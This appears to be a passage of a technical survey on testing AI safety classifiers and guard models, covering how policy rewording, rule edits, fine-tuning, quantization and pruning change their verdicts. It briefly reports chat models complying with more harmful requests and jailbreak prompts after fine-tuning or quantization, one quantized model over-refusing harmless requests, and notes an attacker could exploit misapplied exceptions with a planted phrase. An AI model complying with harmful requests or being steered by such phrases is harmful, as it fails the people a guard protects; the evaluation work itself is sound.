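Without the subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like one of the most fragile judges, even though most of its flips were ordinary variation between runs. Zhang had no such baseline. Random variation is unlikely to explain a 20-point change in a rate, but it may explain some of the smaller changes.

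Changing word choice had the least effect for most judges. Moving the exceptions from inside the rules to a section at the front had the most effect for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. In one case, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request, but the judge called this unsafe in every run with the original policy. With the exceptions at the front, the verdict changed to safe, although the exceptions had no bearing on the case. The flip corrected a mistake, which is another reason not to read a flip rate as an error rate.

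GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model in the test, had no excess flips. This is encouraging for operators who can afford such a model, but the result comes from one judge on 200 records. Results can also depend on the policy. When the researchers repeated the test with a second base policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess of the four smaller judges to the largest. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes on committee reviews, flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

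The judges also flipped on mostly different records. For any two judges, both flipped on less than 20% of the records where at least one did. A list of fragile cases collected with one model will therefore be of limited use after a switch to another.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested rewording outside safety. Five models judged qualities such as whether a chatbot's reply was interesting or an answer was correct, each using five equivalent prompts. The paper measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 across identical runs and 0.80 among ten human annotators working from the same reworded instructions. Across the five prompts, the models averaged 0.40 in the paper's main table, while its headline figure is 0.24. Agreement across prompts was highest, at 0.69,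 when the models judged whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied, which suggests that rewording affects judgments based on concrete criteria less than matters of taste.

Subasic and colleagues found little that would help an operator predict which rewordings are safe. Prompts closer in meaning, as measured by a text-similarity model, did not produce matching classifications more often. The researchers also sorted the prompts by features such as role framing, instruction syntax and output specification, but no feature consistently improved agreement across models. It is therefore risky to generalise from the success of bullet points with GPT-4o-mini.

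### Guard models

Fixed-policy guards keep their rules in their weights, so the prompt's wording should affect them less. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests five guards with seven prompt templates, six written for particular guards and one minimal and generic. Accuracy varied by only 1.0 point for Qwen3Guard-8B and 1.2 points for Granite Guardian 3.3. For ShieldGemma-2B, it ranged from 48.6% with the generic template to 69.3% with the one written for Prompt Guard, which beat ShieldGemma's own template by 6 points. The templates may differ in the harms they list as well as in wording, so this test isolates the effect of wording less well than one using certified paraphrases. Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether the errors were missed harmful requests or safe requests flagged as harmful.

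The paper interprets the stability of the best guards as a sign that they learned general concepts of safety, but they may also be stable because they largely ignore the rules in their prompts. On DynaBench, a Qwen3Guard model of the same size barely responded to the rules in its prompt. Such a guard will be stable under rewording, but it can't follow a new policy. Guards that read their policy from the prompt have to be sensitive to the prompt, so they are more important to test, but none of these experiments tests one with equivalent wordings of a single policy.

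A classifier can be robust to rewording of the request and still change its decisions when someone edits the classifier's own instructions. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) describes tests of the first kind of change, in which researchers added typos, changed the style or paraphrased the instructions given to an agent. For general models acting as guards, the share of verdicts that flipped was at most 1.4 points higher than in a placebo condition.

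### Averaging over several prompts

If each wording adds its own error to the score, averaging the scores from several wordings should cancel some of it. Weng and colleagues tested this on seven models that classify images, or images paired with a text query, as safe or unsafe. They wrote 15 prompts in three groups. Five prompts allowed only a one-letter label, five allowed a short explanation after it, and five allowed a formatted continuation. Paraphrasing within the groups accounted for 87% of the variation in scores between prompts, so the permitted output format was a minor factor. The models most often misclassified the inputs whose scores varied most.

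The researchers measured the quality of the probabilities by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. This measure favors averaging because the negative logarithm is convex, so the loss of an averaged probability can never exceed the average of the separate losses. For example, if two prompts give an unsafe input a 99% and a 1% probability of being unsafe, their losses are 0.01 and 4.61, which average 2.31. The averaged probability is 50%, which has a loss of 0.69.

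The average beat the best single prompt in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset, even when the researchers used the test labels to pick that prompt. The formula doesn't guarantee this result. Averaging three prompts gave 60% of the improvement from a typical single prompt to all 15, and averaging five gave 76%. However, the typical prompt was a weak baseline, with a worse loss in every combination than answering 50% to everything.

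Labelled examples change the comparison, because an operator can use them to choose one prompt and recalibrate its scores. Weng and colleagues did this with training data from one dataset, UnsafeBench, and then applied everything unchanged to another, HoliSafe-Bench. These are the average log losses, with lower being better:

| | Calls per input | UnsafeBench | HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of 15 prompts** | 15 | 0.624 | 0.743 |
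| **One chosen prompt, recalibrated** | 1 | 0.546 | 0.680 |
| **Average of 15 prompts, recalibrated** | 15 | 0.566 | 0.651 |
| **Always answering 40.3%** | 0 | 0.666 | 0.685 |

On familiar data, one well-chosen prompt did better than an average over 15 prompts and took a fifteenth of the compute. On the second dataset, the recalibrated average did better than the single prompt, which is some evidence that averaging protects against choosing a prompt that suits only the data used to choose it. The plain average did not transfer to HoliSafe-Bench, where its loss was worse than that of always predicting 40.3%, the share of unsafe items in the training data, though unlike a constant prediction it could still rank inputs.

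Better probabilities also did little to improve decisions. With thresholds set for 5% false positives on the training data, the plain average caught 29.7% of unsafe inputs in the UnsafeBench test set, and a single prompt chosen for that target caught 30.7%. On HoliSafe-Bench, the average caught 40.7% and the single prompt 35.6%, but the average had slightly more false positives. Even after recalibration, false-positive rates on HoliSafe-Bench still exceeded the 5% target, at 17.4% for the average and 19.5% for the single prompt.

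For classifiers that return only a verdict, a vote across prompts takes the place of averaging. In yes/no tasks, Subasic and colleagues found that the default prompt agreed with the consensus of five prompts 94.7% of the time, and they advise against running the other four. That advice suits quality ratings better than rare violations. If 0.1% of a million requests were violations, a vote that changed even 1% of decisions would change 10,000, ten times the number of violations.

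Their strongest result in favour of voting also doesn't apply to a live classifier. Correlation with human ratings rose most when they kept only cases where more than half the prompts agreed, but a live classifier can't discard requests because its prompts disagree. With two labels and five readable votes, more than half the prompts always agree, so this filter would remove nothing anyway. They also didn't compare five prompts with five runs of one prompt, so some of the benefit they measured may come from repetition rather than varied wording.

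## Experiments that change the rules in the prompt

Unlike rewording a policy, which should leave every label as it was, changing a rule should change some labels. An evaluator therefore has to check both that every request the edit covers gets its new label and that every other request keeps its old one, because a classifier can pass either check and fail the other.

### Target requests and control requests

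Suppose the policy for an office assistant forbids keeping recordings of customer calls for more than 90 days, and the company cuts the limit to 30 days. The targets are the requests whose correct label changes as a result, and the controls are all other requests.

| Request | 90-day limit | 30-day limit | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep the recordings for 60 days** | Benign | Violating | Target |
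| **Keep the recordings for 14 days** | Benign | Benign | Control |
| **Keep the recordings for 120 days** | Violating | Violating | Control |
| **Post the recordings on a public website** | Violating | Violating | Control |

A test set might contain 40 targets, 40 controls with legal periods such as 14 days, and 120 other controls. A classifier that ignores the edit gets only the targets wrong, while one that responds to the edit by flagging any request to keep recordings gets only the 40 controls with legal periods wrong, so both are 80% accurate. In live traffic, where perhaps one request in a thousand is a target, ignoring the edit would lower accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

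After a rule becomes stricter, targets that the classifier fails to relabel are misses, and controls that it wrongly relabels are mostly false alarms. After a rule becomes looser, targets that it fails to relabel are false alarms. Controls close to the edited rule are the most informative, because an unrelated request, such as one to translate an email, will probably keep its label whatever the retention limit is.

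The evaluator also has to update the target labels, because a test set with the old labels would count every correct change as an error. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for text and images, describes building training data this way, by widening or narrowing rules or adding exemptions and then recomputing the label of the same example. In its tests with changing rules, the guard averaged 74.2% accuracy, compared with 64.7% for a general model.

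A real policy change can supply large numbers of both posts whose labels change and controls whose labels don't. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women from the social network RedNote. A policy change gave 10,000 of them a different label, leaving the other 40,000 as controls.

### Editing one rule in a frozen model

In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested targets and controls on a small classifier that reviews the actions of AI agents. They froze its weights and edited five rules, which covered recipients, publication, storage region, data retention and security authorisation. Each rule had six targets and six controls. The classifier computes two outputs from the same internal state, a choice output ("compliant" or "violation") and a safety output ("safe" or "unsafe").

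| | Targets correct | Controls correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice output** | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| **Safety output** | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

Most of the errors came from the retention rule, whose limit was cut from 90 days to 30. The safety output correctly changed to "unsafe" for all six targets, but it also labeled the six controls "unsafe", although they kept data for a legal 14 days. The choice output still labeled all six targets "compliant", along with the six controls. Neither output separated legal retention periods from illegal ones. The safety output would have looked better in a test with only targets, and the choice output in a test with only controls.

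The six failed controls all come from one rule, so the result is closer to one failed rule out of five than to six independent failures out of thirty. Hu and colleagues also wrote the cases from explicit conditions instead of taking them from real use. The result shows that the two kinds of failure can occur separately, but it is weak evidence of how often either occurs.

The same researchers edited the list of categories that the classifier could assign to 24 actions. When they split one category into finer ones, the classifier got 20 of the 24 right, but the four it got wrong were the only ones that needed the new categories. For example, reading a password file should have moved from "Credential access" to "Password file access", but the classifier called it a benign workspace action. Deleting a category and naming a fallback reduced correct answers from 23 to 12, and reversing the order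 of the categories reduced them to 18.

### Removing and shuffling rules

If a company deletes a rule, the correct label for requests that broke only that rule becomes "safe". Li, Zhao and Xiao (*LPG*, 2026) used this to test whether guards rely on the specific rules in their prompts. They took examples labelled unsafe, removed only the rule or rules that each one broke, and counted how often the guard's verdict correctly changed to "safe". On another dataset, they reordered the rules, which shouldn't change any label.

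| Model | Became safe without the broken rule | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| **Qwen3-4B with reasoning** | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| **DynaGuard-8B** | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% |
| **GuardReasoner-3B** | Not tested | 60.7% | 67.1% |

DynaGuard-8B was the only model in the removal test built to read custom policies, and it did worst. In 64% of cases, its verdict did not change to "safe" even though no remaining rule forbade the content. An operator who removed a rule from such a guard could therefore still be blocking much of the content that the rule had covered.

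Li and colleagues conclude that these guards depend on prior ideas about harmful content, but that can't fully explain DynaGuard's behavior. When they removed the entire list of rules, all three models called nearly everything safe, and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, fell below 6% for each. DynaGuard apparently needs some rules in its prompt before it will flag anything, but the content of those rules affects its decisions less than it should.

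The removal test has no controls, so a model that called everything safe would score 100%. Qwen3-4B's 64% may partly reflect a bias toward answering "safe", since its F1 with the full policy was only 27%, compared with 57% for DynaGuard. Qwen3-4B with reasoning is a fairer comparison because its F1 was 55%, about the same as DynaGuard's. Its verdict changed to safe more than twice as often as DynaGuard's.

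In the shuffling test, reordering the rules should not change any verdict. DynaGuard gave consistent verdicts across orderings 87% of the time but lost 7.4 points of accuracy, so its changes were mostly from right to wrong. GuardReasoner-3B was consistent only 66% of the time, yet its accuracy rose. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 80% to 89%. Li and colleagues did not report how often verdicts changed when the same prompt was run again, and ordinary run-to-run variation may account for some of the changed verdicts.

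### Scoring both sides of an edit

A paired score can avoid rewarding a model that gives the same answer regardless of the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced one for image guards. Its benchmark has 265 images and 2,000 combinations of image and policy, and almost every image is acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. For example, a photograph showing nudity might be acceptable under a policy for medical education but forbidden under one for a family service.

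The Policy Shift Score uses every pair of combinations that share an image and type of risk but have different correct labels. A pair counts as correct only if the model classifies both combinations correctly. The score is the share of correct pairs for each image and type of risk, averaged over these groups. A guard that blocks everything would have an F1 of 67% on a test set that is half violations, but its Policy Shift Score would be zero.

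GuardReasoner-VL-3B came close to that pattern, with an F1 of 59.2% and a paired Policy Shift Score of 3.2%. GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower F1 of 57.8% but a Policy Shift Score of 45.5%. An operator choosing between them by F1 would have picked GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which almost never changed its decision when the policy changed. The Policy Shift Score covers only targets, so evaluators would still need controls to check whether an edit affected anything else.

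Song and colleagues also trained their own guard on matched pairs, penalizing it whenever its "unsafe" score under the forbidding policy was not far enough above its score under the permitting one. Their 7B model reached 72.1%. The 3B version scored 79.0% on policies from the family used in training but 50.5% on new ones, so only part of what it learned carried over to new policies.

Text guards have a similar problem. Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard on their paired examples and on reordered rules. On their own test set, AdaGuard-8B was 89.5% accurate and DynaGuard-8B 64.1%. On DynaBench, which DynaGuard's developers built, DynaGuard scored 80.1% and AdaGuard 76.8%. Li and colleagues trained a 4B guard on shuffled rule lists and tested it on a version of DynaBench with shuffled and removed rules. It was 72.2% accurate, compared with 71.8% for DynaGuard-8B. Training on edits helps with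 policies like those in the training data, but a guard's score on its vendor's own benchmark doesn't reliably predict how it will handle a customer's next edit.

### Many rules at once

Most real policies contain many rules, and *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models apply them together. Each of its 1,000 conversations comes with three policies. The first contains independent rules. The second adds exceptions that waive other rules and conditions that make them stricter. The third has a similar structure but uses invented terms, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. The model must list every rule that the conversation breaks, typically about six.

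Exact match is the share of cases in which the list is completely right. The benchmark's main metric, rule matching rate, gives some credit for near misses. If G is the set of rules actually broken, FP the number of rules wrongly listed and FN the number wrongly omitted, a case matches at threshold τ when

max(FP, FN) ≤ ⌊(1 − τ) × |G|⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The rule matching rate averages the share of matching cases over thresholds of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Suppose a conversation breaks six rules and a model omits one of them and lists one wrong rule. The larger error count is 1. The formula allows one error at 0.7 and 0.8 and none at 0.9 and 1, so the case earns half credit.

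These are the exact-match rates:

| | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average rules per policy** | 16.1 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| **GPT-5.5, whole policy** | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| **gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy** | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| **gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time** | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Accuracy falls partly because there are more rules to get right. A model that judges each rule independently with accuracy a gets all K rules right with probability a^K. GPT-5.5's 54.0% on 16.1 rules corresponds to 96.2% accuracy per rule. The same per-rule accuracy on 28.7 rules would give 33%, close to its actual 35.3%, so exceptions and conditions seem to have lowered its accuracy little beyond the effect of the extra rules. With invented terminology, the same calculation predicts 28%, more than twice GPT-5.5's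 actual score. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the prediction at the second level is 18%, but the model scored 2.0%. These comparisons are rough because errors on one conversation are unlikely to be independent, but a gap that large suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b has trouble combining rules.

An experiment in which the models judged one rule at a time supports this. The guard's average rule matching rate rose from 23.6% to 52.4%, while GPT-5.5's rose only from 54.2% to 55.5%. However, Zhang and colleagues also organised the relevant context around each rule in advance, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the number of rules. The gain may come partly from having each exception beside the rule it modifies.

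When the rules were independent, models often matched keywords without checking who had said something or whether the speaker had denied it. When the policy had exceptions, models often applied one because of a single phrase, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. A request classifier that makes this second mistake will fail to flag a request it should flag, and an attacker could cause the mistake by adding the right phrase.

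A request classifier usually needs to make only one decision, so if a request breaks six rules, recognising any one of them is enough to flag it. However, false alarms accumulate across rules. If each of 30 rules wrongly flags 0.1% of benign requests, independently of the others, the policy wrongly flags 3.0% of them. Splitting the policy into one call per rule would therefore require a very low false-positive rate for each rule, as well as 30 times as many calls.

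*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a similar measurement of exact agreement. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. The 120b model was right on 46.3% of inputs, the 20b model on 43.6%, GPT-5 with reasoning on 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner on 52.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. If there were ten, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each, and if there were five, to about 86%.

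A classifier can stay accurate when the policy is long. On policies of 51 to 100 rules, AdaGuard-8B correctly judged whether there was a violation in 88.4% of cases and named the exact set of broken rules in 77.2%, almost the same as its averages over all lengths. Its training set included policies that long. Feng and colleagues also point out that the examples differ between length groups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

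Putting more policies in one prompt can also change how readily a classifier flags cases. Jev-Guard normally selects one of 73 policies before it reviews an action. When Hu and colleagues instead put all 73 in the prompt, accuracy on 86 labelled cases rose from 66% to 79%. The classifier missed 11 of 50 unsafe cases instead of 28, but wrongly flagged 7 of 36 safe ones instead of 1. In signal detection terms, its sensitivity (d′) fell only slightly, from about 1.8 to 1.6, while its criterion (c) fell from 1.0 to almost 0, meaning it flagged cases more readily. Accuracy rose because most of the test cases were unsafe. Where violations are rare, the same change would probably lower accuracy.

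### Policy length and drafting

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the online-safety organisation ROOST, recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens based on early testing, although the model can still give reasonable output with policies of about 10,000 tokens. It also reports that each additional policy in the prompt causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy. For a policy with several categories, the guide suggests compressing each category to 300 to 600 tokens. Ten categories would then take up 3,000 to 6,000 tokens, so the advice limits the length of each rule more than the length of the whole prompt.

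Shortening a policy too much can reduce accuracy. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tests a system that drafts moderation rules from web searches. Replacing a detailed section with a one-sentence description lowered performance in three of four domains. Average F1 was 0.68 with no policy for the domain, 0.69 with the short description and 0.75 with the drafted rules. Policies written by people did best overall. Summarising the drafted rules could also reduce accuracy. Palla and colleagues found that a verbose policy was the least accurate of their versions. The two findings are consistent if the useful detail is in concrete cases and not in longer explanations.

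OpenAI's guide divides a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. It recommends four to six short examples near the boundary, on both sides. For the retention rule, requests to keep recordings for 30 and 31 days would mark the boundary better than requests for 5 and 500 days. The guide also recommends avoiding words such as "generally" and "usually", and stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Stating precedence addresses the trouble with exceptions in SafePyramid. OpenAI gives no measurements of how much any of these recommendations helps.

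The guide suggests running a revised policy on content before rollout to find definitions that are too broad. This shows which labels changed, but someone still has to decide which changes are correct.

### Prompted policies or trained classifiers

The main argument for keeping the policy in the prompt is speed. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) explains that a platform can edit a sentence instead of retraining a model when a new harm appears or its norms change. With a fixed-policy classifier, an operator facing the RedNote policy change would have to correct 10,000 of 50,000 labels before retraining. Some operators accept that work. Anthropic, for example, trained its rewritten biology rules into its classifier's weights.

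Neumann and colleagues argue that changing a prompt is slower than it seems, because people still have to write, evaluate and trial the new one. They also argue that instructions alone can't guarantee a model's behaviour, and call for sensitivity analyses of prompts. The experiments on edited rules support both arguments. Developers who keep the policy in the prompt don't need labels for training, but they still need them to test targets and controls.

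Accuracy is the main argument for a trained classifier. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be preferable for more complex risks. Its user guide gives a lower figure, thousands of examples. Neither the guide nor the evaluation report includes the comparison behind the claim, but OpenAI has little incentive to understate its own model's performance. A trained classifier is therefore the better choice for a stable rule with plenty of labelled examples, and a prompted policy is better for a rule that is new or still changing.

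Lu and colleagues propose keeping the model and prompt fixed and editing a library of past cases instead. Their system finds the 16 cases most similar to a new post, discards any that aren't similar enough, and classifies the post by a vote among the current labels of the rest. If no cases remain, the post goes to a human reviewer. After a policy change, moderators still have to relabel the affected cases, but the model doesn't need retraining. The system did better than prompting and fine-tuning in the paper's tests, with precision of up to 86.8% and recall of up to 90.1%.

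## Experiments that change the model's weights

A developer can read a prompt edit line by line, but a weight change can alter billions of numbers at once, and nobody can tell from those numbers which requests it will affect. Developers change the weights by fine-tuning the model, storing its weights in fewer bits, pruning parts of it or replacing it with a newer model. Most experiments on the first three measured how often chat models refuse harmful requests. These results apply only partly to request classifiers. A chat model also has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but it does so while writing an answer and has no adjustable threshold.

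### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, adjusting the weights to make the desired outputs more probable. This procedure does not protect what the model learned earlier unless the new examples also exercise it.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to classify the outputs as refusal, compliance or "ambiguous" (neither). They repeated the training with a penalty meant to preserve the guard's ability to recognize harmful content.

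| Guard | Output | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Granite Guardian 3.0-2B** | Refusal | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| | Ambiguous | 15% | 100% | 20% |
| **WildGuard** | Refusal | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| | Ambiguous | 65% | 90% | 80% |
| **Llama Guard 3 8B** | Refusal | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| | Ambiguous | 90% | 75% | 65% |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning can erase a guard's safety training. Something clearly broke in Granite Guardian, but the scoring makes it hard to tell what. A guard's job is to label requests, which is different from refusing them. According to Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a correct answer to a harmful request is "unsafe" plus the categories violated, and the guard's score is the probability of its first token. A search for refusal phrases would miss that answer, which probably explains why 90% of Llama Guard's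 outputs counted as ambiguous before any fine-tuning and why its "refusal rate" rose afterwards.

Another problem is that the training data, Alpaca, contains no classification labels, so it trained the guards to write answers instead of verdicts. A guard could therefore lose its output format but still distinguish harmful requests internally. This might be just as bad for a deployed system, since the software would get no usable verdict, but it would be much easier to fix. A comparison with guards fine-tuned on labelled requests in their own format would have shown whether the guards lost only the format or also the ability to distinguish harmful requests.

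Hossain and colleagues offer evidence from Granite Guardian's internal representations that it lost the distinction itself between harmful and benign prompts. In the model's last layer, the distance between the average harmful prompt and the average benign one fell from 12.19 to 0.00, and the layer's similarity to the original model's representation also fell to 0.00. Values of exactly zero are odd, though, because ordinary forgetting would leave some difference between prompts. The difference would disappear if the layer returned the same output for every input, but a numerical failure during training could also produce these zeros. The paper reports no repeated training runs that might rule out such a failure.

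The test had 20 prompts, so WildGuard's fall from 35% to 5% is a change from seven refusals to one. None of the prompts were benign, so the test could not measure the false-positive rate, and a guard that refused everything would have scored 100%.

The proposed remedy adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = task loss + λ × safety penalty

Before fine-tuning, the researchers run a small set of harmful and benign prompts through the original guard and find the 32 directions in its internal states that best separate the two groups. Fine-tuning then includes a penalty that grows with the square of movement along those directions, and movement along the most active ones is penalized most heavily. The penalty's multiplier, λ, rises when the new task and the penalty push the weights in opposite directions and falls when they push them the same way.

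The penalty restored most of Granite Guardian's lost refusals and half of WildGuard's. A second test used Llama Guard 3 to classify WildGuard's outputs on four sets of harmful prompts. The share classified as harmful rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning but was 3.6% with the penalty. This result is encouraging, but the test treats WildGuard as a chatbot that might write something dangerous, so it doesn't show how many harmful requests WildGuard would label benign.

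There is stronger evidence that harmless fine-tuning makes chat models less safe. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on Alpaca and on a similar dataset, Dolly, using five random seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. In every case, the models fulfilled substantially more of 440 unsafe requests after training. After four passes over Dolly, one model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests depending only on the seed, so someone comparing two single training runs could easily mistake chance for an effect.

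Fraser and colleagues also had one model answer the training questions itself and fine-tuned it on its own answers. This did much less damage, which suggests that unfamiliar training text was the main cause of the damage. If the same holds for guards, labelled requests in the guard's usual format should be safer training data than general instructions.

### Fewer bits per weight

Models usually store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization rounds the weights to 8 or 4 bits so the model fits on cheaper hardware. At 4 bits, each weight takes one of 16 values, which the software rescales for each small group of weights.

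*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) is the large test closest to request classification. It quantized two of Cloudflare's decision models, which choose one answer from a fixed list, such as the intent behind a bank customer's message. One 4-bit format shrank the larger model from 54 GB to 17 GB. The table gives the share of 2,400 decisions that differed from the 16-bit version's on the same serving software. The last row gives the range for changes that didn't alter the weights, such as restarting the server or switching software.

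| Change | Clef-flash (9B) | Clef (27B) |
|---|---|---|
| **8-bit, Q8_0 format** | 0.88% | 1.04% |
| **8-bit, FP8 format** | 2.12% | 1.62% |
| **4-bit, Q4_K_M format** | 5.79% | 3.50% |
| **4-bit, NVFP4 format** | 5.79% | 5.67% |
| **No change to the weights** | 0–0.83% | 0–0.92% |

Both 4-bit formats changed more decisions than any restart or software switch. FP8 also changed more decisions than a restart in both models, although the researchers had predicted, before analysing the results, that it would not.

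Some of these changes barely showed up in overall accuracy. On the full set of 31,275 questions, the Q4_K_M version of Clef got 436 answers wrong that the original had got right, but corrected 430 of the original's errors, for a net loss of six.

Researchers disagree about how quantization affects the scores behind such flips. Blagojevich and Sunderland report that Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) found that it shrinks decision margins (the gap between the chosen answer's score and its rival's) roughly in proportion to their size. The fitted shrinkage predicted flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1 percentage point. Shrinkage alone flips no decisions at a threshold of 0, because it only rescales the scores, but it allows smaller errors from other sources to flip them.

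*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) instead treats rounding as added noise, as in the bell-curve model of scores. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a decision with margin m flips with probability Φ(−|m|/σ). Across 30 combinations of quantization method and reward model (a model that scores how good a response is), 89% to 100% of the decisions that flipped had margins below 2σ. The formula was less accurate for language models acting as judges. For one 4-bit judge, Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, including many with margins of 3σ to 5σ. Prompted classifiers resemble judges more than reward models, so an operator who rechecks only borderline requests after quantization may overlook many flips.

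### Rounding error compared with random error

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested whether the particular pattern of weight changes caused by rounding matters, or whether any weight change of the same size would have the same effect. The study used three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in two settings. In the "forced start", Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and checked whether the model continued to comply. In the "free start", the model wrote the whole reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around safety training).

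With a forced start, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. With a free start, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreaks, down from 45.0%. The third model, Qwen3-4B, did not change significantly in either setting.

The 4-bit version of Llama complied with fewer jailbreaks, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%). If compliance with a jailbreak counts as a miss and refusal of a harmless request counts as a false alarm, sensitivity (d′) is about 1.4 for both versions, while the criterion (c) falls from about 0.6 to 0.3. By this rough estimate, quantization made Llama more likely to refuse but no better at recognising harm.

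To separate the effect of the rounding errors' pattern from that of their size, Kaya computed the rounding error E, the difference between each rounded weight and the original. Kaya then built seven models with other errors of the same size. Three used E shuffled within small groups of weights, three used random Gaussian noise, and one used E with its sign reversed. The table gives the change in harmful or compliant replies in percentage points.

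| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual 4-bit rounding** | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| **Average of six random errors** | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| **Rounding error with its sign reversed** | −3.0 | +3.7 |

If a small weight change shifts behaviour roughly in proportion to its size, reversing the change should reverse the effect, and the effects of random changes should average out. The results fit this. Halving the rounding error also roughly halved Llama's shift, to 5.8 points. The probability the model assigned to ordinary text hardly changed, so a routine quality check on that text would probably have missed the shift.

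The evidence for Llama is weaker than the averages suggest. Its six random errors produced shifts from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and the three shuffled ones averaged nearly half the real shift. Neither reversed error had a statistically significant effect by itself. Still, these results show why bit width doesn't predict the direction of a change. AWQ, another 4-bit method, reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's, and Q4_K_M, also 4-bit, shifted neither model.

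Many labels could also change without changing the overall rate. In the forced-start test, quantizing Llama to 4 bits changed the label of 18.5% of replies, but the overall harmful rate stayed the same. Even at 8 bits, 10.1% of Llama's labels changed. Chat replies are more prone to such changes than the output of the many classifiers that write only a label, because one different word early in a reply can lead to a different answer.

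Kaya recommends using 8-bit versions where memory allows and comparing every 4-bit version directly with the original. Results on other tasks are a poor substitute for that comparison. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) found that at 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost at most 3% of its score on each of four medical benchmarks but refused 17.8% fewer harmful medical requests.

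Quantizing a model badly can also make its output unusable. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that SmoothQuant raised the share of invalid outputs from Gemma-7B-Instruct on a safety test from 0.2% to 99.8%. Four other methods kept the share at 0.2% or less.

### Quantized guard models

The few direct tests on guards have been reassuring so far. Red Hat AI compared Meta's Llama Guard 4 with an 8-bit version on public safety datasets. Recall fell from 77.6% to 76.9% on AART, a set of adversarial prompts, and rose from 93.1% to 93.5% on AdvBench Behaviors. The recall and F1 figures imply 100% precision on both sets, so the sets probably contain only harmful prompts and can't be used to detect new false alarms. The recall figures also don't show how many individual verdicts changed.

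Meta has also made a 4-bit version of its smallest Llama Guard 3 that is about 440 MB, a seventh of the original's size. It had a better F1 and a better false-positive rate than the original in English and in five of eight other languages. Rounding alone would be unlikely to improve both, so other changes to the model probably contributed. The result shows that a 4-bit guard can perform well, but not that an operator can safely round an existing guard's weights without testing the result.

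### Pruning

Pruning removes weights, or whole components, that seem to contribute little. The simplest method sets the smallest weights to zero. A weight that matters little for general text might still matter for recognising a rare harm, so pruning could damage safety while leaving ordinary performance intact.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, applied both quantization and pruning to six chat models and gave each version the same 100 harmful prompts. They report how many outcomes changed and how many refusals each version lost. Subtracting the lost refusals from the changed outcomes gives the refusals gained. These are the totals over the six models, out of 600:

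| Change | Outcomes changed | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8-bit** | 43 | 19 | 24 |
| **4-bit** | 80 | 34 | 46 |
| **10% of weights pruned** | 63 | 28 | 35 |
| **20% of weights pruned** | 84 | 44 | 40 |

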